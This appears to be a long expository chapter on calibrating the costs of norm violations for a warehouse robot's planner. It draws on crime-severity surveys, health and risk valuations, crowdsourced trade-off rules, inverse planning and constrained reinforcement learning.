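Criminologists have the most experience in putting numbers on wrongs. In the early 1960s, police statistics counted a stolen wallet and a murder as one crime each. Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang wanted an index that gave more weight to serious crimes. For *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964), they asked nearly 800 students, police officers and judges in Philadelphia to rate descriptions of offences, and they built the index on magnitude estimates. It gives an event 26 points for each person killed, 7 for each person who needs hospital treatment, 4 for each person a doctor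 treats and discharges, and 1 for each minor injury. The index adds these points up, so they work like violation costs.

Wolfgang later directed a much larger study, the National Survey of Crime Severity, which the US Bureau of Justice Statistics published in 1985. Interviewers spoke to 60,000 adults over six months from July 1977. They told each person that stealing a parked bicycle had a seriousness of 10 and asked for other crimes in proportion. Each person rated 25 crimes, and twelve versions of the questionnaire covered 204 crimes between them. The researchers then expressed each crime's seriousness relative to the theft of one dollar. These are some of the scores from Bureau of Justice Statistics' *The Severity of Crime*:

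| Crime | Score |
|---|---|
| Bomb in a public building, 20 people killed | 72.1 |
| Same bomb, one person killed | 43.9 |
| Same bomb, one person injured, no treatment needed | 33.0 |
| Same bomb, 20 people injured, no treatment needed | 30.5 |
| Factory knowingly pollutes a city's water, 20 people die | 39.1 |
| Same pollution, one person dies | 19.9 |
| Same pollution, no consequence mentioned | 13.0 |
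| Same pollution, one person ill, no treatment needed | 6.9 |
| Stabbing someone to death | 35.7 |
| Trying to shoot someone dead, but the gun misfires | 16.4 |
| Shoving or pushing someone, no treatment needed | 1.5 |

Most of this order is plausible, and the Bureau reports that people broadly agreed about specific crimes. But some pairs are in the wrong order. A bombing that injures 20 people scores lower than one that injures a single person, and a fire that does $500,000 of damage scores 22.3, while one that does $100,000 scores 24.9. The Bureau says this happened because nobody saw all 204 crimes, so many of the people who rated one version of the bombing never saw the other. Pollution with no stated consequence also scores higher than pollution that causes one mild illness, perhaps because people imagined something worse.

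The scores also rise very little with the number of victims. Killing 20 people with a bomb scores only 1.6 times as much as killing one, and for pollution the ratio is about 2. On the Sellin–Wolfgang index, 20 deaths get 20 times as many points as one. A planner that used the survey's scores as costs would choose one bomb that kills 20 people (72.1) over two bombs that kill one person each (87.8 in total).

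People in the survey may have been rating how wicked the bomber was, and a bomber who kills 20 people may not be 20 times as wicked as one who kills a single person. If so, the scores are unsuitable for a sum over victims.

The survey includes a score for the norm in the warehouse example, but such scores can be badly misleading when used to set a robot's costs. A fatal stabbing scores about 24 times as much as a push. If a push costs 5 moves and the designer uses this ratio for everything else, killing someone costs about 119 moves. The robot would then choose a patrol with a killing over a detour of 120 moves. People who rate a stabbing as 24 times as serious as a push may be using the numbers loosely to show that it is much worse, and they probably don't mean that 24 pushes are as bad as one stabbing.

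The scores also depend on who answers the questions. Victims of crime gave higher scores than other people, and older people considered large thefts more serious than younger people did. If a designer asks only supervisors how bad it is for a robot to push someone, the scores will leave out the views of the workers it will push.

### Loss of health and the price of risk

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health people around the world lose to each disease and injury. To compare a year of back pain with a year of blindness, it needs a disability weight for each condition, from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. A year lived with a condition weighted 0.2 counts as a loss of 0.2 years of healthy life.

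*Common Values in Assessing Health Outcomes from Disease and Injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) used paired comparisons for the 2010 version of the study. The questions, which covered 220 conditions, described two people with different conditions in plain language and asked which one was healthier. In five countries, 13,902 people answered in household or telephone surveys, and another 16,328 answered on a website. Their answers showed how far apart the conditions were, but not where they fell on the scale from 0 to 1. To place them on that scale, the web survey also asked people to compare two health programmes, one that would prevent a rapidly fatal illness in 1,000 people and one that would prevent a non-fatal condition in a larger number.

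The change in method greatly affected some weights. Earlier versions of the study gave blindness a weight of about 0.6, based on the judgements of small panels of health professionals, who traded off numbers of people with different conditions. In the 2010 version the weight was 0.195. One likely reason is the word "healthier" in the question. A blind person can be in excellent health, so people who take the word literally will give blindness a low weight, even if they would hate to lose their sight. A utilitarian designer who wants to know how much a robot's mistake would reduce welfare should be wary of borrowing such a weight.

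Governments more often use a price, the value of a statistical life. This is the total amount that people will pay for many small reductions in the risk of death that add up to one death avoided, not the amount one person would accept to die. The US Department of Transportation, in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $13.7 million for 2024. At this value, 100,000 people would each pay $142 to reduce their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000.

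Such a price can be converted into moves. Suppose one push in 100 million leads to a fatal fall, and a move costs the company 1 cent. At that price, the risk of death from each push comes to 14.2 cents, which adds about 14 moves to c. If the designer also asks people how bad a push is, their answers may already include this risk, in which case adding 14 moves would count it twice.

In 2026, two US agencies changed how they use these prices. One is the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household products. Its *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2024) recommended a higher value for children than for adults. It cited society's spending on baby-proofing and safety caps for medicines, as well as research on what people will pay to protect children. CPSC withdrew the guidance on 24 February (CPSC, 2026), and in a press release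 accused it of "double-counting the lives of children" (CPSC, 2026).

The other change was at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which announced on 12 January that it would no longer put a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations*, 2026). The EPA's reason was that its earlier figures had given the public false precision. In *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (2026), Hubbell and Krupnick reply that the agency still counts what regulations cost companies, although those figures are uncertain too, and that it had published ranges along with its single estimates for decades. An EPA spokesperson told The Republic, in response to critics, that not monetising a health effect is different from not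 valuing it.

That answer can be right for an official, who can read about asthma and weigh it against dollar amounts. It doesn't work for a planner that minimises total cost, because a harm without a number adds nothing to the total. If a designer leaves out c because they are too unsure of its value, the robot will plan as though c were zero.

Disability weights measure lost health, the value of a statistical life measures what people will pay to reduce a risk, and crime-severity scores measure how wrong people think an act is. These measures can differ widely. An attempted killing in which the gun misfires damages no one's health, but it scores twice as high for severity as selling spoiled cooking oil that sends a customer to the doctor (8.2). A man stabbing his wife to death scores 39.2 and a woman stabbing her husband to death scores 27.9, although one person dies in each case.

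The price of risk also depends on how much money people have. The Department of Transportation's figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and has since risen 56% with prices and real incomes, but causing a death has not become 56% more wrong. A designer who wants c to represent welfare can start from health weights or prices, while one who wants it to represent the wrongness of the act needs judgements like those in the crime surveys. Adding these different measures into one total requires a reason to think their units are equal in value.

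### How strong is a norm?

Few warehouse norms appear in crime surveys or medical tables, but a designer can ask people how strong an everyday norm is. The psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues argue that people think of norms as varying in strength. Ordinary language has a range of terms for this, and most speakers would agree that something "forbidden" breaks a stronger norm than something "frowned upon". If Malle and his colleagues are right, a designer can roughly estimate the strength of dozens of norms by asking people to choose the phrase that fits each one, which is much easier than asking them for a number of moves.

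The phrases give an order and perhaps some spacing, but no costs. Suppose people place pushing past a worker at level 2 on a five-level scale, entering an office without knocking at level 3 and blocking a fire exit at level 4. The designer finds by matching that a push costs as much as 5 moves and a blocked exit as much as 300. If each level adds the same amount, entering the office costs about 150 moves. If each level multiplies the cost by the same factor, it costs about 39. The scale doesn't show which assumption is right, so the designer also needs to match at least one norm in the middle.

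A norm's strength also changes with the circumstances. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied the norm against cutting in line. They recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed attention checks. Each person read short stories about lines at a deli, an airport security check or a bathroom, and judged whether it was acceptable for someone to skip the line. In one story, a customer eating soup has dropped his spoon and needs another.

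Participants also estimated how long the line-cutter would delay everyone, how much the person would gain, how much the others would lose, and what would happen if people were always allowed to do this. Awad and colleagues asked about harm and acceptability separately so that they could check how far harm explains acceptability. They suggest that it doesn't explain it fully. A customer who cuts in for a glass of tap water may hold up the line just as long as one who cuts in for a soda, but people usually accept only the request for water.

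For the warehouse, this means asking the supervisor separately about a push on a routine patrol and a push on the way to an injured worker. If she gives 8 moves for the first and 1 for the second, an average would be wrong in both situations. But if she gives the lower cost only because an injured worker is waiting, and the planner already has a cost for that worker's delay, the designer should use 8 in both situations to avoid counting the emergency twice.

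### Combining judgements about several violations

With one violation and many people, the designer can take the median answer, so that half of the group thinks c should be at least this high and half thinks it should be no higher. The median also gives people little reason to exaggerate. Suppose a worker thinks a push is worth 10 moves and expects everyone else to say about 5. If the designer takes the average, the worker can raise it as far as he likes by giving a large enough number. With the median, an answer of 1,000 has the same effect as an answer of 10. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), a paper on crowdsourced moral preferences, notes that earlier researchers recommended medians for this reason.

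Difficulties begin with a third item. Conitzer, Brill and Freeman (2015), in *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs*, proposed letting a whole society vote on questions such as how many bags of landfill trash are as bad as using one gallon of gasoline. They had environmental policy in mind, but their questions are matching questions about bad activities, which is what a designer needs for violations. They gave an example with three voters:

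| | Gallons of gasoline as bad as clearing an acre of forest | Bags of trash as bad as using a gallon of gasoline | Bags of trash as bad as clearing an acre of forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Voter 2 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Voter 3 | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| Median | 200 | 2 | 300 |

Each voter's answers are consistent, because the first two numbers in each row multiply to give the third. But no set of costs fits the medians. If a bag of trash costs 1, then a gallon of gasoline costs 2, and an acre of forest has to cost both 400 (200 × 2) and 300 (the last median).

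*Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs* (Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) looks for a rule that always returns consistent ratios and stays as close as possible to the votes. One candidate picks the consistent set of ratios with the smallest sum of absolute differences from the voters' ratios. In the example it returns 200, 1.5 and 300. It changes the number of bags per gallon because half a bag is a small difference compared with 50 gallons or 100 bags.

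This makes the result depend on the units. If the voters measure forest in a unit 10,000 times smaller, both forest ratios become tiny, and the rule adjusts one of them instead. A gallon of gasoline is then worth 2 bags of trash again, although no voter has changed their mind about either.

Conitzer and colleagues recommend taking the logarithm of every ratio before measuring the differences. An answer that is double what it should be then counts the same whether the ratio is 2 or 200, so changing the units makes no difference. They prove that, among rules that minimise a sum of distances, only this rule both passes a strict test of independence from units and always selects the median when there are two activities. The rule is also quick to compute, because logarithms turn the condition x × y = z into log x + log y = log z, which standard optimisation software can handle even with many activities.

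In the example, the logarithmic rule gives more than one answer. The medians are inconsistent by a factor of 400 ÷ 300 = 4/3, and three changes would fix this while staying equally close to the votes: lowering the 200 to 150, lowering the 2 to 1.5, or raising the 300 to 400. Splitting the correction among them is just as good. The votes therefore support any value from 1.5 to 2 bags for a gallon and from 300 to 400 bags for an acre, as long as the ratios are consistent. A designer can use these ranges to judge how precise the costs are.

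The way the designer divides up a question also affects the answer, so whoever chooses how to present it can influence the result without changing any votes. In another of Conitzer and colleagues' examples, using gasoline contributes one unit to global warming and one unit to dependence on foreign energy. One voter thinks the unit of global warming is as bad as 2 bags of trash and the unit of energy dependence as bad as 1. Another thinks 1 and 2, and a third thinks 1 and 1. The median is 1 bag for each effect, so gasoline gets a total of 2. But if the voters compare gasoline with trash directly, two of the three say 3 bags, so the median is 3.

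Dividing a question still has the advantage of separating facts from values. We can use accident records to estimate how often a push makes someone fall, so people need only judge how bad a fall is compared with a delay. In online voting, one person can also register under several names, and using the median does not remove this weakness. Conitzer and colleagues also leave open whether voters could gain from exaggerating under the logarithmic rule when there are more than two activities.

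### Answers that barely change and people who refuse

All these methods assume that people have a view about the trade-off and can report it. The crime scores that hardly change with the number of victims are one sign that this assumption can be wrong. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues found an even weaker effect of numbers in the early 1990s, when they asked people what they would pay to stop birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. They told one group that this would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

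People were more likely expressing how they feel about birds drowning in oil than reporting a value per bird, which would have been 4 cents in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the last. In 1997 Richard Carson, an economist who defends such surveys, listed more than 30 studies in which people did offer more money for a larger benefit. But even a detectable increase can be much too small for a cost that the planner will multiply by the number of violations.

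Other people refuse to answer. *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) studies values that people say they would not trade for anything, especially money. For example, someone may think that destroying a natural forest is wrong whatever the benefits. People with such values also tend to say that the amount doesn't matter, and that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. If a respondent feels this way about pushing, matching gives no number and magnitude estimation gives an arbitrary large one.

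Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, found that people can object even to considering an exchange. In one story, a hospital director can pay for a transplant that will save a boy's life or spend the money on other hospital needs. Participants thought worse of a director who deliberated at length than of one who decided quickly, even if he saved the boy. When the director had to choose which of two boys to save, they approved of long deliberation. Tetlock calls an exchange of something sacred for money a "taboo" trade-off, and a choice between two sacred things a "tragic" one.

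Ginges, Atran and colleagues found a related effect outside the laboratory in 2007. They asked about 600 Israeli settlers and more than 1,200 Palestinian refugees and students about possible peace deals. People who regarded the land or rights in question as sacred were angrier about a deal with money added than about the same deal without it.

A designer can use Tetlock's distinction when choosing what to ask. "How much money is it worth to avoid injuring a worker?" is likely to offend people, but most will try to answer "Should the robot risk injuring this worker to bring a first-aid kit to that one?", even though it is hard. If the designer also knows how a minute's delay to the first-aid kit compares with a wasted move, they can combine the two comparisons to express the cost of risking an injury in moves.

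Many people also become less firm in their refusals when the designer asks further questions. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, asked people with protected values to think of counterexamples, and many then admitted that some benefit could justify the act. People were also more willing to trade when the harm was small and unlikely. This suggests that "never" sometimes means "not for any reason I can think of". A supervisor who says that the robot must never push anyone might accept a light push if the alternative is leaving someone in a burning room.

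If she still refuses, the designer shouldn't drop her answer, because leaving out the people who object most strongly to pushing would lower the cost of pushing. Suppose the designer asks nine people, and six give costs of 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10 moves while three refuse to name any number. Without the refusals, the median is 5.5. If the designer counts each refusal as higher than every number given, the median of all nine is 8.

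### A procedure for the designer

The following steps will not make the answers precise, but they show the designer how imprecise they are.

1. Describe the violation and its circumstances in enough detail for everyone to imagine the same thing. "The robot nudges a standing worker aside at walking pace on a routine patrol" leaves less to guess than "pushing". State whether people should judge the harm or the wrongness of the act, and take any facts, such as injury rates, from records.

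2. Ask by two methods with different weaknesses, such as matching and paired comparison. Include the people who will bear the violation, and vary the order of the questions. Kern and Bales (1980), in *Measuring the Severity of Self-Reported Delinquency*, did this with 172 students. They gave 85 of them a fixed scale and 87 magnitude estimation, with three different orders of offences for each method.

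3. Ask about one push, two pushes and ten. If the supervisor gives 8 moves for one push and 15 for ten, a fixed c cannot represent her view. The designer has to find out whether she really thinks the later pushes matter less or did not take in the number.

4. Compare violations in threes and multiply the ratios. Suppose a push is worth 8 moves and blocking a fire exit is as bad as 30 pushes. A blocked exit should then be worth 240 moves. If people who compare it with moves directly say 120, the designer can show them the conflict and let them revise their answers, or use the logarithmic rule to find the closest consistent set.

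5. Follow up each refusal with a small risk and a serious alternative. Record those that remain as refusals, since they may call for a rule instead of a cost.

6. Record a range, together with the method behind each end of it. Hubbell and Krupnick describe how the EPA, when two major studies gave different death rates from air pollution, reported both and warned against averaging them, because nobody knew which was more likely to be right. The same applies when matching and paired comparison disagree.

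The supervisor's answers about a push put c between 4 and 9 moves. Of the four patrols in the earlier example, plan B has the lowest cost if c is below 6, and plan C does if c is above 6, so this range doesn't determine which plan the robot should follow. The designer can then ask her whether she would rather have the robot in her warehouse take 14 moves and push one worker, as in plan B, or take 20 moves and push nobody, as in plan C.

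## Learning costs from behaviour or computing them from a target

The supervisor's answers narrowed the cost of a push, c, to between 4 and 9 moves. A designer can also get a number without asking anyone, either by inferring which costs would explain people's behaviour or by setting a limit on violations and calculating the cost that keeps the robot within it.

### What a detour reveals

Inverse planning works backwards from a plan that somebody chose to the costs that would give that plan the lowest total cost. Suppose a worker on her way to the loading bay walks six extra steps to avoid pushing between two colleagues who are talking. If she is minimising the total cost of steps and intrusions, then c, the cost of an intrusion, is at least 6 steps.

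One detour gives only a lower limit on c, because she would have taken the same route if c were 7 or 7,000. To find an upper limit, the designer has to see her push through. If she does so on a day when the way round would take 15 extra steps, c is at most 15. Days when the shortest route is clear don't help, because she would take that route whatever the value of c.

The worker has to walk the extra steps herself, so she has less room to exaggerate than someone answering a question. But the designer can't see her reasons. The worker may have gone round because she dislikes one of the two colleagues, which would make c look higher than it is. People also do things they believe are wrong. If she pushes through because she is late and feels bad about it afterwards, the upper limit of 15 inferred from her behaviour may be well below the cost she would defend.

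She may not be consistent either. Suppose she takes the six-step detour on three days out of four. No fixed c explains this if she always picks the cheapest route, so the designer needs a model of her lapses. A common one makes each route less likely by a constant factor for every extra unit of cost. If that factor is about 2.7 (the mathematical constant e), the odds of a detour are e^(c − 6) to 1. Odds of 3 to 1 then give

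c = 6 + ln 3 ≈ 7.1

If she is more erratic and each unit makes a route only 1.1 times less likely, the same three days out of four give a c of about 17. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how erratic the designer assumes she is.

### Learning penalties from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise a reward, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from behaviour. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed research on ethical agents in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* and listed seven papers that use inverse reinforcement learning or a variant.

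Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, used it to learn the costs of breaking unstated rules. Their agent crosses a grid of 81 cells. It starts with the ordinary costs, which are 4 for a straight move and about 5.7 for a diagonal one, and the reward of 10 for reaching the goal. Certain cells, colours and directions of movement also carry a penalty of 50, which the agent has to infer from the routes of a demonstrator that was given the penalties.

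The program starts with a guess at the penalties and calculates how often an agent with those penalties would enter, say, a blue cell. If the agent would do so more often than the demonstrator did, the program raises the penalty on blue, and if less often, it lowers it. It repeats this for every cell, colour and direction until the frequencies match, using the constant-factor model of lapses described above. Because the costs of ordinary moves are fixed from the start, the penalties are in the same unit as those costs.

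This procedure has the same problem as the single detour. If a demonstrator never enters a blue cell, the calculated frequency is always slightly too high, and the program keeps raising the penalty until something else stops it. Glazier and colleagues acknowledge that many reward functions can lead to the same behaviour.

They tested the program on random grids in which one move in ten failed and sent the agent in a random direction. With up to 100 demonstrations, it almost never reported a penalty where there was none, and it rarely missed a real one. For this test, they converted each penalty into a probability that the cell, colour or direction was restricted. Every true penalty was 50, so the results show that the program can identify what is penalised, but not that it can distinguish a penalty of 20 from one of 50, which a designer would need in order to calibrate c.

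The demonstrations came from a simulated agent that followed the best possible policy, so the experiment did not learn from any person's trade-offs. "Human-like" in the title refers to a later stage, in which the agent has to balance reaching the goal against obeying the rules it has learned. Glazier and colleagues based this stage on a psychological theory in which a person considers one factor at a time, switches between factors at random and gradually builds up a preference.

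They give an example that a weighted average of the two considerations cannot reproduce. An agent that pursues only the goal chooses three actions with probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and an agent that follows only the rules chooses them with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. People tend to pick the middle action as a compromise. Under any weighted average, its probability stays at 1/3, and at least one of the other two actions is as likely or more likely. Plan D, the patrol that no violation cost could select, was a similar compromise. In 100 simulated worlds, the agent based on the psychological theory took shorter routes and broke fewer rules than the agent that used a weighted average. Glazier and colleagues planned to run experiments with human decision makers next.

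### What a ratio of 50 to 4 implies

Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation*, used the same kind of grid to study an agent that switches between habit and deliberation. Every move costs 4 and every violation 50, so one violation costs as much as

50 ÷ 4 = 12.5 moves

With a penalty of 50, the agent should accept up to 12 extra moves to avoid a violation, and break the rule if avoiding it would take 13. The grid is only nine cells wide and the agent can move diagonally, so it can get from any cell to any other in at most eight moves. Detours of 13 extra moves are probably rare, and the penalty works almost like a ban here. On a site a hundred times larger, the agent would regularly break the rule under the same penalty.

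The numbers have other consequences that a designer might not notice. Moving left into a restricted blue cell can break three rules at once, which costs 150, as much as 37.5 moves. Reaching the goal earns 10, the cost of 2.5 moves, and a single violation costs five times that. A three-move trip costs 12 and earns 10, so an agent that could decline the task without penalty would decline almost every trip.

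The penalty also affects how close the agent goes to a restricted cell, because one move in ten ends in a different neighbouring cell, chosen at random from the other seven. With a penalty of 50, each move made next to one restricted cell adds an expected cost of 50 × 0.1 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.7, about a sixth of the cost of a move. With a penalty of 500, it would add 7, and the agent would make one extra move to keep its distance. An observer could use such detours to tell a very high penalty from a moderate one, even if the agent never breaks a rule on purpose.

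A ratio of 12.5 suits an experiment about habit and deliberation, but it is not evidence of how bad any violation is. Vishwanath and colleagues say they often found it hard to see abstract examples with forbidden areas as about ethics in particular.

### Replacing hand-set numbers with a model of the harm

In *ME*, Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025) also worry that such numbers are arbitrary. They ask why a designer should penalise a medical drone 10 points for each minute of delay rather than 50. They cite a survey of research on self-driving cars in which the penalty for a collision ranged from 10 to 1,000. They propose calculating the value of each outcome from the mathematical models that specialists in the field already use, which would remove "the error-prone middle human".

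For a drone that carries a defibrillator to someone in cardiac arrest, they used a published formula for the chance of survival after t minutes:

survival = 0.549 × t^(−0.584)

Increasing the delay from one minute to two lowers the chance of survival from about 55% to 37%, while increasing it from ten minutes to eleven lowers the chance by less than one percentage point. A fixed penalty per minute would be the same for both increases.

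Rigley and colleagues compared such models with rewards that a programmer had set and adjusted by hand. They used three tasks: dropping disaster aid, flying over a game reserve without scaring the animals, and delivering the defibrillator. They built five grids for each task, and in each grid they trained one agent on the model and five on hand-set rewards.

| Task | Agent trained on the model, compared with the hand-set agents |
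|---|---|
| Disaster aid | Relieved more damage in total than their average in 4 of 5 grids, though the best of them sometimes did better |
| Game reserve | Disturbed no wildlife in any grid, while they often did |
| Defibrillator | Gave a higher chance of survival than their average, and matched the best of them |

The comparison favours the models because Rigley and colleagues measured success in the disaster and defibrillator tasks with the same formulas they used to train the agents. It still shows how much the hand-set results varied with the numbers the programmer chose.

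A model of harm also contains value judgements. For the disaster task, Rigley and colleagues multiplied predicted deaths, people affected and property damage together, assuming all three are equally important. A 10% rise in property damage therefore increases an area's claim to aid as much as a 10% rise in deaths, and a utilitarian would want a reason for treating them equally. The model can supply facts about harm, such as the chance of survival after a delay, but someone still has to decide how a death compares with a damaged building.

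### Recovering the values implicit in a system

Inverse planning also works on machines. A company that buys an automatic system may not know what trade-offs its makers built in. *Ethics2vec* (Bontempi, 2025) shows how to estimate them from the system's errors.

Take a self-driving car that gives everything in its path a score for how likely it is to be a pedestrian, and brakes if the score is above a threshold. It can make two kinds of error, braking for a plastic bag or failing to brake for a person. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds needless stops. If the makers chose the threshold that minimises the total loss, then at that point a slightly lower threshold would save exactly as much in misses as it would lose in needless stops. This gives

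L_FP ÷ L_FN = (dTPR ÷ dFPR) × (P_P ÷ P_N)

L_FP is the loss from a needless stop, and L_FN is the loss from failing to detect a pedestrian. The first ratio on the right is the extra share of pedestrians the car would detect, divided by the extra share of other objects it would brake for. P_P and P_N are the proportions of pedestrians and of other objects.

Suppose that 1 object in 100 is a pedestrian, and that a slightly lower threshold would make the car detect an additional 1% of pedestrians and brake for an additional 2% of other objects. Among 10,000 objects, the car would detect one more pedestrian and make 198 more needless stops. If the current threshold is optimal, the car's makers treated one missed pedestrian as equal to 198 needless stops.

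Bontempi imagines a car trained in the Arizona desert and then sold in Naples. If 1 object in 10 in Naples is a pedestrian and the error rates stay the same, the lower threshold would catch ten more pedestrians but cause 180 more needless stops. A driver who accepts the car's current threshold would then be treating a missed pedestrian as equal to only 18 needless stops, even though the software hasn't changed.

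For systems that choose from a continuous range, such as a car choosing its speed, Bontempi compares how each risk changes with the choice. If driving slightly faster would raise the risk of an accident by one in a million and lower the risk of arriving late by one in a thousand, a car whose present speed minimises its expected cost treats an accident as 1,000 times as bad as being late.

Bontempi tested the method on 20 simulated decision systems and recovered ratios close to the true ones. Each system used the threshold that minimised its loss, so the method's central assumption held by design. If an engineer left a real car's threshold at its default setting, the method would still produce a ratio, but the ratio would not be evidence of anyone's values.

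### The smallest weight that secures compliance

A designer who already knows how the robot should behave can calculate the cost that produces this behaviour. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021) call this ethical embedding. They keep one score for the task and others for ethics, then look for a weight on the ethical scores that guarantees ethical behaviour.

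Their method evaluates policies, which are rules that give an action for every state. Each policy has a task score, a norm score that falls with every violation, and a praise score that rises with every good deed. A policy is ethical if no other policy does better on the norm score or on the praise score. It is ethical-optimal if it also has the highest task score among the ethical policies. The aim is to find a weight w at which every policy that maximises

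task score + w × (norm score + praise score)

is ethical-optimal.

Such a weight exists whenever at least one ethical policy does. An unethical policy has lower ethical scores than an ethical one, so the ethical policy has the higher total once w passes some threshold. There are finitely many policies to consider, so any w above the largest threshold is enough. However, there may be no ethical policy. If the robot could do a good deed only by pushing someone, no policy would be best on both ethical scores, and the guarantee would not apply.

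Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate the method with a game in which rubbish blocks an agent's way. The agent can throw the rubbish at another agent, which costs 10 on the norm score, or take it to a bin, which earns 10 for praise. Three policies are best at some weight:

| Policy | Task | Norm | Praise | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
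| Avoid the other agent, ignore the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Take the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The praise score is 2.4 instead of 10, presumably because the program discounts later rewards. The policy changes at the two break-even points, (4.67 − 2.27) ÷ 10 = 0.24 and (2.27 − 0.59) ÷ 2.4 = 0.7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set w to 0.71, and the agent learned to use the bin. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) extended the approach to several agents that learn together.

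*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) relies on the same existence result but finds the violations automatically. A logic program receives the norms and the facts of the situation, and if it can prove that an action is forbidden, the agent receives a fixed penalty. Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies count as ethical, and so sets it to 1. The problem of choosing a number remains, because the agent multiplies the penalties by w before adding them to its task score, and a smaller penalty needs a larger w to have the same effect.

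Neufeld tested the approach on a small version of the game Pac-Man in which eating a ghost earns 200 points but breaks a norm. An ordinary learning agent ate 0.851 ghosts per game on average, and an agent with the weighted penalty ate 0.142. When the logic program also blocked forbidden moves during play, the second agent ate 0.001 ghosts per game and won slightly more often. Most of the violations that remained under the penalty alone were therefore avoidable. The theorem guarantees that the best policy is ethical if the penalty's weight is large enough, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will find that policy in 9,000 practice games.

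### From a limit on violations to a cost

Ethical embedding aims for the best ethical scores available. A designer willing to tolerate some violations could instead select policies that meet minimum thresholds on separate moral scores, as *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests.

The simplest version for a planner is a cap on the number of violations. Glazier and colleagues describe a standard framework that gives the agent a budget for violations, where a budget of zero is a hard constraint.

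The Lagrange multiplier, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, converts such a limit into a cost. Suppose the designer wants the plan with the lowest task cost t that has at most k violations. Instead of enforcing the limit directly, the planner minimises

t + λ × (v − k)

where v is the plan's number of violations and λ (lambda) is the multiplier. Since λ × k is the same for every plan, this ranks plans exactly as the total-cost formula does with c equal to λ. The task is then to find a λ at which the cheapest plan stays within the limit without giving up more time than necessary.

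For the four patrols A to D, which take 10, 14, 20 and 13 moves and have 3, 1, 0 and 2 violations, the results are as follows:

| Limit on pushes | Fastest plan allowed | Multiplier that selects it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | A (10 moves) | Below 2 |
| 2 | D (13 moves) | None |
| 1 | B (14 moves) | Between 2 and 6 |
| 0 | C (20 moves) | Above 6 |

A program can find the multiplier λ by trial and error. It starts λ at zero, runs the planner, and raises λ if the plan has more violations than the limit or lowers it if the plan has fewer. If the limit is one push and λ changes by 1.5 for each push above or below it, the planner first returns A, which is two pushes over. The program raises λ to 3, the planner returns B, and the search ends.

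With a limit of two pushes, λ settles around 2 and the planner switches between A and B, so it keeps to the limit only on average. A designer who wants the limit to hold every night has to enforce it directly. If the limit is zero and every route involves a push, λ rises forever.

The multiplier also shows how changing the limit affects the length of the patrol. Tightening the limit from one push to none adds 6 moves, while relaxing it from one to three saves 4 moves, or 2 per push. The values 6 and 2 are the ends of the range for λ in the third row. A manager can use this to decide whether preventing the last push is worth 6 extra moves, but the calculation doesn't determine whether it is, or justify the original limit.

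### A measure of temptation

A cost computed from a target depends on what the robot would gain by breaking the norm so, as with the storeroom promises, it changes when the building's layout changes. If the manager moves a rack so that avoiding a worker takes 12 extra moves instead of 6, the cost needed for full compliance doubles, even though the worker minds being pushed no more than before.

The same is true in the rubbish game. The agent gains 2.4 points on its task by throwing the rubbish at the other agent, so any cost above 2.4 is enough to stop it. If the gain doubled, the cost would have to double too. At the chosen weight of 0.71, the cost is 7.1, nearly three times what is needed. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had to raise the weight that far to get the agent to use the bin. Because the same weight applies to both ethical scores, the final cost of hitting someone with rubbish depends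 on how inconvenient the bin is.

This becomes dangerous when a designer uses such costs to compare violations. Suppose a robot needs 12 extra moves to avoid pushing a worker in one warehouse, but only 1 to keep the fire exit clear. Costs of 13 for a push and 2 for a blocked exit are then enough to make it comply fully. If the company moves the robot to another building, where it has to either push a worker or block the exit, it will block the exit because that has the lower cost. But the push has a higher cost only because it took more moves to avoid in the first building, not because anyone judged it to be worse than a blocked fire exit.

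Costs inferred from behaviour can mislead in the same way. The worker who walked six extra steps showed that c was at least 6. If the detour had added twelve steps and she had still taken it, the lower limit would have been 12. A designer who uses these lower limits as costs is recording the length of the detours people happened to face.

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, instead separates the moral judgement from the layout. Her delivery robot learns rules that link facts to obligations, such as that a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue. The rule applies wherever the same facts hold, however far the robot has to go, and contains no number that the designer would have to recalculate for a longer bridge.

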